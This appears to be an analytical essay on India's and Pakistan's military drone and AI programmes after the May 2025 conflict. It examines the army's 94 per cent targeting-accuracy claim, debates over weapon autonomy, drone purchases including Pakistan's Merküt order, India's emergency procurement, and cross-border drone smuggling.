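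Saxena, a retired lieutenant general, is most concerned about the quantity of India's counter-drone equipment. He writes that India has far too few drone-detecting radars, and that all its systems for jamming and destroying drones could together handle far fewer drones than it expects to face. If he is right, the success of May 2025 is weak evidence of how the same defences would cope with a much larger attack.

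### What 94 per cent accuracy could mean

At a briefing on 6 October 2025, reported in Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), Lt Gen Sahni said that the army had used around 23 applications to build a common picture of operations, intelligence and logistics. According to Sahni, AI tools, including small language models, combined data from different sensors, assessed threats and reviewed events from the previous three hours. He said a weather application also helped artillery crews aim at long range.

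The system for locating targets drew on about 26 years of data that Indian agencies and armed services had recorded on Pakistani equipment, including its frequencies and signatures, where it had moved, and which units operated it. The army trained a model on these records and combined it with live information. In principle, the system could then identify the type of equipment emitting a new radio signal, and probably its unit, and use past movements to suggest where else that unit might go.

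The press accounts differ on what the army measured. ThePrint quoted Sahni as saying that the model achieved 94 per cent accuracy in pinpointing where a gun or missile unit "would be located on the border". The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* reported more than 94 per cent accuracy in locating enemy assets and enabling targeting. Rediff quoted him as claiming over 90 per cent accuracy in tracking sensors and the units they belonged to.

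An accuracy of 94 per cent could describe very different results. Suppose Pakistan has 200 guns and missile units near the border. If the system predicts 100 positions and 94 are right, then 94 per cent of its predictions are correct, but it has found only 47 per cent of the units and missed 106. If it instead lists 376 positions and finds 188 units, it has found 94 per cent of them, but half the listed positions are wrong, and an artillery commander who fired at all of them would waste half the ammunition.

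A third measure, the share of map squares labelled correctly, would be nearly worthless. If the army divided the border area into 10,000 squares and Pakistan had one unit in each of 200, a program that marked every square as empty would be right 98 per cent of the time without finding any of the units. All of these scores also depend on how close a prediction must be to the true position to count as correct. An error of two kilometres may be acceptable for sending a reconnaissance drone, but not for aiming a shell.

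The army does not appear to have published what the 94 per cent figure measures or how it was tested. A model trained on radio emissions should work best against units that transmit. It could miss a battery that stayed silent, and a score that counted only the model's predictions would leave out that miss. The claim is also mainly about mobile weapons near the border. The air bases that India struck on 10 May were in fixed, known places, so successful strikes on them would not confirm it.

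Sahni said that a human remained in the loop throughout. How well that safeguard works depends on what the person can check. If an officer receives 100 positions and six are wrong, live drone video might expose the errors, but looking again at the same screen probably would not. In Asianet Newsable's *Indian Army advances AI transformation for technological self-reliance*, an army major general said that AI applications against deepfakes had to be more than 99.5 per cent accurate. That is a different task, but a 6 per cent error rate is twelve times the limit he set.

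### The promised language model

Sahni also said that a military large language model would be "fully functional, post testing and validation" within six months, by about April 2026. The army does not appear to have announced that it met this date. In late November 2025, The Tribune's *Army embraces AI revolution, launches boots to bytes plan* described building the army's first such model as the second phase of a project called Ekam.

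The uses of Ekam that the army has shown are more modest. *Sashakt, Surakshit and Viksit Bharat goal aimed at building a nation*, on Rajnath Singh's website, describes it as a platform for running open-source and Indian AI models. At the India AI Summit in February 2026, the army presented it as a closed network offering chat, translation and summaries, according to Millennium Post's *Indian Army showcases dual use AI technologies at India AI Summit*. These functions could save staff a lot of time, but they are very different from choosing targets.

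The armed forces have since also turned to a private supplier, the Indian company Sarvam, which announced an agreement in October 2026 with the headquarters that coordinates the three services. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026) reported that the agreement would last five years. According to the company's account in Prokerala's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026), it will supply models including its own Sarvam 105B. The ministry's priorities include decision support, target acquisition and data fusion, with human oversight of operational decisions. These are a vendor's statements about future work, so they are not evidence that the army's own model exists or that Sarvam's works in combat.

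The navy has requested its own foundation model in *Design and Development of Sovereign Multi-Modal Foundation Model*, a notice from iDEX, the defence ministry's innovation scheme. The request includes evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The army has said much less about how it tests its models.

### Do these reports support greater autonomy?

Saxena expects a future attack to open with large numbers of drones that overload the national air-defence network, leaving it unable to manage the aircraft and cruise missiles that follow. His solution is a separate network called SAKSHAM, which would handle drones near the front and keep them from interfering with the main work of IACCS and Akashteer. Saxena calls all drones, swarms and loitering munitions "autonomous weapons", including those that a pilot steers, so his account of their importance in May is not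 evidence that machines chose the targets. SAKSHAM could work with people approving every shot.

The pace of the attacks in May does not show that human decisions were too slow. Narang's highest estimate for the night of 8–9 May is 500 drones at about 36 places over roughly three and a half hours. That averages 14 drones per place, or one every 15 minutes. But if all 14 arrived within five minutes, a crew would have about 21 seconds for each. Software that sorted the tracks and suggested weapons would then help, and one could reasonably argue for letting a gun fire automatically at anything that entered a small, closed area.

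Subramani argues that technology has shortened the time between detecting a target and acting on it. In Prokerala's *CDS General Raja Subramani unveils India's blueprint for future warfare* (2026), he said that a military able to harness AI effectively would have "a decisive advantage in future conflicts", and that success would depend equally on highly trained people. AI can speed up a decision by giving a commander the right information, which is how Sahni described its use in May, so faster decisions do not necessarily require a machine to make them.

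Jamming gives a more direct reason for autonomy in attack. A drone that loses its link to the operator must turn back, crash or continue by itself, and a weapon that can recognise its target has a better chance of finishing the mission. The Harpy already recognises targets by their radar signals. But the open frequencies that Indrabalan criticised have simpler remedies, such as the encrypted links he proposed, and India could try those before letting more weapons select targets. The government's Press Information Bureau, in the same document that praised the operation's air defences, said the future lay in "autonomous drones with AI-driven decision-making", though it reported no use of such drones in May.

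Chopra, by contrast, told Rana that loitering munitions had been highly effective but that the broader lesson was the integration of sensors, networks and weapons. He credited the defence against drones to a combination of jamming and physical destruction. He expects people to remain "on-the-loop, if not always in-the-loop". A person on the loop supervises a weapon and can stop it, but need not approve each attack. Chopra is therefore willing to accept more autonomy than Sahni described, even though he does not think unmanned weapons were the main reason for India's success.

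The possible consequences of a mistake make autonomy hardest to justify in attacks across the border. If a defensive gun destroys the wrong small drone, India may lose only a drone, although the same error against an airliner would be a catastrophe. A weapon that selects the wrong target inside Pakistan could hit something that Indian leaders had decided to spare, and Pakistan would have to judge whether they had ordered the strike. If Pakistani commanders believed Dawn's description of the Harop, which allowed for full autonomy, they could not know whether a strike was India's decision or a machine's error, and they might have to respond before finding out. Because both countries have nuclear weapons, using autonomy to save a few seconds in an attack could be very dangerous.

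## What the two countries have bought since, and the argument over speed

Pakistan sent hundreds of drones towards India in May 2025, and on 18 September 2026 it signed an agreement to buy 100,000 Merküts, small FPV drones made by Pasifik Teknoloji of Türkiye. The buyer is the National Radio and Telecommunication Corporation (NRTC), a state-owned electronics company. According to Turktime's *Savunma sanayiinde dev ihracat*, which summarises Pasifik's stock-exchange filing, the three-year agreement also covers 500 Deli loitering munitions, 250 Korgan ground robots for support and surveillance, and 35 unmanned helicopters of two sizes. The drones are to be assembled and produced in Pakistan under the agreement, but Pasifik did not disclose which parts Pakistan would make or how much technology it would transfer.

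Pasifik first announced the deal in May 2026 without naming the buyer. Its notice on KAP, the Turkish disclosure platform for listed companies, described a framework agreement with a "friendly and allied country" and called it the company's first defence export. Daily Sabah's *Turkish company signs deal to export 100,000 kamikaze drones* reported that Pasifik's shares rose sharply the next day. Field tests, evaluations by the intended users and pilot training took place between the framework of 4 May and the September agreement, according to Savunma Günlüğü's *Pasifik Teknoloji'den Pakistan'a Stratejik İHA Ortaklığı ve Teknoloji Aktarımı* (2026). The framework had listed 500 Korgans, twice the later number, so its quantities were not firm. Pasifik has a reason to publicise large numbers, but a listed company risks penalties for a false filing, so the filing is fairly good evidence that the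 contract exists.

In mid-November 2026, Turktime reported that deliveries would start soon. K-News' *Пакистан закупит у Турции 100 тысяч дронов-камикадзе* (2026) added that the contract's value and exact delivery dates were still undisclosed.

If the 100,000 drones arrived evenly over three years, Pakistan would receive about 91 a day. Four days' supply would roughly match the 300 to 400 drones that India reported on the night of 8–9 May 2025, but the Merküt could not repeat most of that attack. Militarnyi's *Turkey to Supply Pakistan With 100,000 MERKÜT FPV Drones and Localize Production* (2026) gives it a range of up to 8 kilometres and a flight time of 20 to 30 minutes. Its warhead holds 1,000 small steel balls and is effective within about 20 metres. From Pakistani territory, it could hit soldiers, vehicles and radars near the border, but not most of the air bases and towns that India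 named as targets. The order therefore strengthens Pakistan much more for close fighting along the border than for strikes deep inside India.

### Powerus and possible Ukrainian technology

Much less is public about Pakistan's deal with Powerus, an American drone company founded in 2025. Powerus co-founder Brett Velicovich said a memorandum with the Pakistan Army included an initial order for unmanned aerial systems. In Geo News' *Pakistan Army, US drone maker Powerus sign MoU including initial order* (2026), he declined to give its value or any details.

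Dominican Republic Post's *Pakistan's new drone deal is with Trump-backed firm also selling to India* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera report, distinguishes the order from the memorandum. Pakistan's defence ministry placed what Powerus called a "limited procurement order". The memorandum with the army creates no obligation to buy and is subject to American law and government approval. Bilal Khan, the founder of Quwa, told Al Jazeera that Pakistan already made, or could make, every drone Powerus had shown. Two of President Donald Trump's sons are investors in the company, and Pakistan has been trying to improve relations with Washington, so the order may also have a diplomatic purpose. Powerus says the sons have no role in its business.

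The link to Ukraine is through another company, G1 Exploration, which owns the designs of seven Ukrainian drone models. IANS's *US firm offers to supply Ukrainian drones to Pakistan* (2026) reports that Powerus has a contract to commercialise systems developed in Ukraine and has offered Pakistan access to the technology. Powerus has not named the systems in Pakistan's order, so the order is not evidence that Ukrainian designs have reached Pakistan.

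IANS's *India should focus on potential Ukrainian drone technology transfer to Pakistan* (2026) reports that Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of drones and missiles, is exploring an offer to Pakistan. It considers deliveries unlikely while Ukraine is at war with Russia, and expects training, software and manufacturing methods to matter more than the number of drones imported. This is sensible, since a factory can keep producing drones after a shipment has been used up. But both IANS reports draw on articles in one Indian outlet, India Narrative, so they should count as a single source.

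India may benefit from the same technology. Less than three months before the Pakistani order, Powerus gave an Indian manufacturer the exclusive right to make and sell its interceptor drone in India. IANS traces the company's Guardian interceptors to its partnership with G1 Exploration.

| Pakistani project | What the parties have announced | Order or contract | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasifik drones and robots | Framework, May 2026 | Three-year agreement, September 2026 | Due to start soon, as of mid-November 2026 |
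| Powerus drones | Memorandum, September 2026 | Limited order; value and type undisclosed | None reported |
| Fire Point technology | No announced deal; reported interest, August 2026 | None reported | None reported |
| Turkish combat-drone assembly site | No announced deal; reported plan, December 2025 | None reported | None reported |

The information about the assembly site in the last row comes from a Bloomberg report, which Army Recognition relayed in *Türkiye to open combat aerial drone assembly plant in Pakistan*. Front-line units may already have some Turkish drones. The Week's *Pakistan's 'Divine Strike' at Sir Creek* (2026) reported that Pakistani naval commandos at new posts in the disputed coastal marshes had Turkish attack drones, though this doesn't show when Pakistan bought them.

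### India's emergency procurement

India has bought much of its newer equipment through emergency procurement, a fast route that the defence ministry approved in 2016 after an attack on an army camp at Uri. Each service's headquarters can sign contracts worth up to Rs 300 crore, and suppliers must deliver within a year of signing. Peri counts six rounds. The second followed India's air strike at Balakot in 2019, and the third and fourth came during the standoff with China. The fifth, in late 2024, was mainly for counter-terrorism equipment. The ministry approved the sixth within days of the end of Operation Sindoor.

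India had selected the Igla-S shoulder-fired missile for a large regular purchase, which then stalled for over a decade. The army eventually used emergency purchases to get a weapon it needed, but in much smaller numbers than it had planned. It bought launchers and missiles in the second emergency round and more missiles in the fourth.

Peri puts the sixth round at up to Rs 40,000 crore and says it was meant to replenish stocks. Kumar (2026), in *The Coming Military Drone Moment in India*, gives Rs 30,000 crore, especially for drones, counter-drone systems, loitering munitions and electronic warfare. The lower figure might cover only part of the round, but neither author explains the difference. Peri's account is probably more reliable, because Kumar wrongly places the attack that led to the conflict in Pulwama instead of Pahalgam. Both figures are for money made available, not the number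 of drones that arrived.

### The Army's roadmap and a forecast order

In April 2026, the Indian Army published a 50-page roadmap for drones and loitering munitions. It lists 30 types in 80 variants, for surveillance, strike, air defence, logistics and special roles. The Tribune's *Operation Sindoor accelerated indigenous drone development and counter-measures* reports that the army prepared it with help from Drone Federation India, an association of more than 550 drone companies. Manufacturers can use the roadmap to see what the army expects to need, but it does not commit the army to any particular purchase.

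The army has also set up drone training centres at 19 existing establishments. By March 2026, it had trained more than 50,000 people, and it wants every soldier to be able to operate a drone by 2027. The army has more than a million soldiers, so at least 95 per cent still had to be trained then. Kumar's claim that the forces receive no drone training is therefore wrong, but his other complaint, that operators are routinely transferred between posts, could still apply. The number of people trained is also little evidence that they can hit a moving target with an FPV drone while someone jams its signal.

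In a widely noticed forecast in June 2026, Smit Shah, the president of the same industry association, told Reuters that the next phase of tactical drone purchases might exceed Rs 200 billion, compared with Rs 30 billion in recent orders, with deliveries over 18 to 24 months (*India set for $2-billion drone order in biggest buy, industry body says*, 2026). The defence ministry did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the forecast rested on an association whose members would receive the money and which had helped the army define its needs. Shah may well have had good information, because the association works closely with the government, but talk of a large order also helps his members attract investors.

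| Indian figure | In crore | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth emergency round, May 2025 | 40,000 or 30,000 | Money available for several kinds of equipment |
| Recent tactical drone orders, June 2026 | 3,000 | Orders, according to Shah |
| Next phase of tactical drones, June 2026 | Over 20,000 | Industry forecast |
| Defence ministry approval, March 2026 | 238,000 | Transport aircraft, missiles and armed drones; drone share undisclosed |

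Shah said the new orders might use a fast-track route for urgent needs. The emergency rules that Peri described in October 2025 cap each contract at Rs 300 crore, so orders worth Rs 200 billion (Rs 20,000 crore) would require at least 67 contracts. Deliveries over 18 to 24 months would also miss the rules' one-year deadline. India could place many separate contracts, use another fast route or relax the rules. If the ministry doubled the cap, for example, the minimum would fall to 34 contracts.

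The cap is less restrictive for the cheapest drones. IANS reports that the US Department of Defense agreed to pay Powerus $2.5 million for 1,500 FPV drones with control kits and spare parts, or about $1,670 each. At that price and the exchange rate of June 2026, one emergency contract would cover nearly 19,000 drones. Pakistan's 100,000 would cost about $167 million, less than the cost of two of the 31 MQ-9Bs that India ordered in 2024. Indian and Turkish prices may differ a lot, and an MQ-9B can fly much farther than a Merküt and monitor large areas of ocean. But the comparison helps explain why so many people now want cheap drones in large numbers.

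Those numbers have prompted talk of an arms race. Pakistan's military spokesman, Lt Gen Chaudhry, denied that Pakistan was in one, saying, "We respect Indian military capabilities," according to Business Today's *Powerus Pakistan drone deal ups stakes* (2026). The timing is consistent with his denial, because Pasifik's framework followed the Indian roadmap by only a few weeks and its parties had probably been negotiating for longer than that. Still, each country is preparing for more drones than it faced in May 2025, and each can cite the other's announcements when seeking funding.

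### How fast India should buy

One argument for buying faster is that drone technology changes quickly. Kumar writes that it changes every three to six months and that India is failing to keep up. He notes that the MQ-9Bs ordered in October 2024 will not start to arrive until 2029. Ramesh Chandra Padhi, a former army officer who now works for the drone maker IG Defence, told Reuters that the army was using emergency or fast-track purchases to bring in drones "on a very large scale". Padhi's employer stands to gain from such purchases, but the regular process can leave soldiers waiting for years, as it did with the Igla-S.

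Yet if Kumar is right about the pace of change, even the emergency route is slow. A drone delivered a year after signing would be two to four generations old, and one delivered after two years would be four to eight. Pakistan has the same problem, since its three-year agreement spans six to twelve generations at that pace. A jammer that defeats one Merküt could defeat most of the others unless Pasifik and NRTC keep changing the design.

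India's 80 variants offer some protection against a single countermeasure, but they also mean smaller production runs and more kinds of spare parts. If the army divided Rs 20,000 crore equally among them, each would receive Rs 250 crore, less than one emergency contract. That would buy many types of drone but not many of each. The army could instead spend the money on a few types, ordered in successive batches with new radios or software in each. Reuters reports that the ministry has been encouraging repeat and interim orders for this purpose. Such batches differ from the small stop-gap purchases that Peri describes, because the supplier can expect another order and so has a reason to keep improving the drone.

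The ministry has also eased its testing rules, which saves time. But the independent trials Narang proposed could show, before the army buys thousands of drones, whether the drones would survive the first day of a war.

The BrahMos cruise missile is the best argument for patience. India began fitting it to the Su-30 fighter in 2013. Russia offered to do the work for $200 million, about Rs 1,300 crore, but India did it at home for around Rs 80 crore. India first tested it four years later and then modified 40 aircraft. BrahMos missiles were among those that damaged Pakistan's air bases on 10 May. The integration work cost well under the cap for emergency purchases, but no supplier could have finished it within the one-year deadline. An armed force that relied mainly on emergency purchases would tend to miss projects like this one.

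BrahMos is also a success chosen with hindsight. Kumar points to the Rustom and TAPAS drones, Indian projects that have gone on for years without a clear date for entering service, and blames slow state-owned companies and uncertain funding. A long programme can produce a weapon that nobody could have bought quickly, or nothing at all. India needs a way to identify failing programmes early, such as ending funding if a prototype hasn't flown by a fixed date.

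Peri wants to repair the regular system. He welcomes what emergency procurement achieved but thinks the forces' preference for it shows that the Defence Acquisition Procedure, the ministry's main rulebook, does not work well enough. In October 2025, the ministry was reviewing the 2020 edition, with the stated aim of meeting operational needs in a "timely manner". Peri wants the revised procedure to set a definite time frame for capability development, and his first operational priorities are networks and combining sensor data. His argument is stronger for these than for FPV drones. A network has to connect equipment from several countries and last for decades, whereas an army can replace a cheap drone after a few months.

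### Foreign parts and software

Neither country can yet build drones in large numbers entirely from its own components. Quwa's *Building Synergies Between Pakistan's Private and State-Owned Defence Companies* reports that private drone makers in Pakistan do their own design work but import all their motors, circuit boards and fibre-optic cable. Quwa thinks state companies, including NRTC, could supply some of these parts. On 14 May 2026, ten days after the Pasifik framework, Pakistan's defence production ministry met private drone makers to discuss closer cooperation, according to Quwa's *Why Pakistan Is Turning to Private Firms to Build Its Drones*. Assembly in Pakistan would create jobs and skills, but if the motors were still imported, a foreign supplier could halt production during a war.

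India has restricted imports of defence products from countries with which it shares a land border. Kumar says this has cut off cheap Chinese parts and deterred investors, but Shah told Reuters that venture investment had increased as orders became more predictable. Both could be right if investors dislike the higher costs but expect the government to pay them. The restriction probably makes each Indian drone more expensive, but it reduces the risk that China could disable or withhold a component. The extra cost is easier to justify for an autopilot or a radio than for a plastic frame.

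Software and integration rights create a less visible dependence. Peri gives the example of India's Tejas light fighter, which the country wanted to arm with the European Meteor missile. The manufacturer, MBDA, would agree only if the aircraft carried an Indian or European radar, because integration meant exchanging sensitive details. India chose an Israeli radar in 2018, and the plan to add the Meteor fell through. A quick purchase of a foreign drone could similarly limit which weapons or networks India can connect to it later.

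### Smuggling and terrorism by drone

Much of this argument assumes another short war between armed forces. In *Beyond Conventional War*, Lt Gen Syed Ata Hasnain, a retired commander of India's Srinagar-based corps, argues that the Pasifik deal also deserves attention because cheap drones could change Pakistan's proxy conflict with India, in which he says it has supported militants for almost four decades. Irregular groups have traditionally needed recruits, training and supply networks, and drones could replace some of these. A drone attack may also leave investigators unsure who ordered it, making it harder for India to decide how to respond.

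India's Border Security Force seized 294 drones along the Punjab border in 2024. Smugglers had used drones to carry narcotics, small arms and ammunition, and Hasnain believes the smuggling gave networks based in Pakistan valuable practice. He also cites the drone attack on the Jammu air force station in June 2021. Militant activity had shrunk back towards the Line of Control after 2014, and he asks whether drones could extend its reach again.

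The seizures average less than one a day, compared with hundreds of drones in a single night during the conflict. The figure includes only the drones that Indian forces found, so the number that crossed could be much higher. A defence against smuggling therefore needs sensors and people on duty all year along a long border, and investigators who can trace a captured drone to its operator. Large stocks of anti-aircraft shells would do little to stop smuggling. Hasnain adds that India's needs differ from Pakistan's because India does not aim to sustain an insurgency across the border, so it should not simply copy what Pakistan buys.

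The Merküt's short range strengthens part of his argument, because the drone could threaten a target deep inside India only if someone first brought it close. Police and border guards would therefore have to deal with it before air-defence crews did. But militants do not need a state contract for 100,000 military drones to carry out drone attacks. *The Evolution and Implications of Militant Drones' Diffusion into Pakistan's Threat Landscape*, published by Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, cites police data showing over 100 militant drone strikes in Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province in the first half of 2026, before NRTC signed its agreement.
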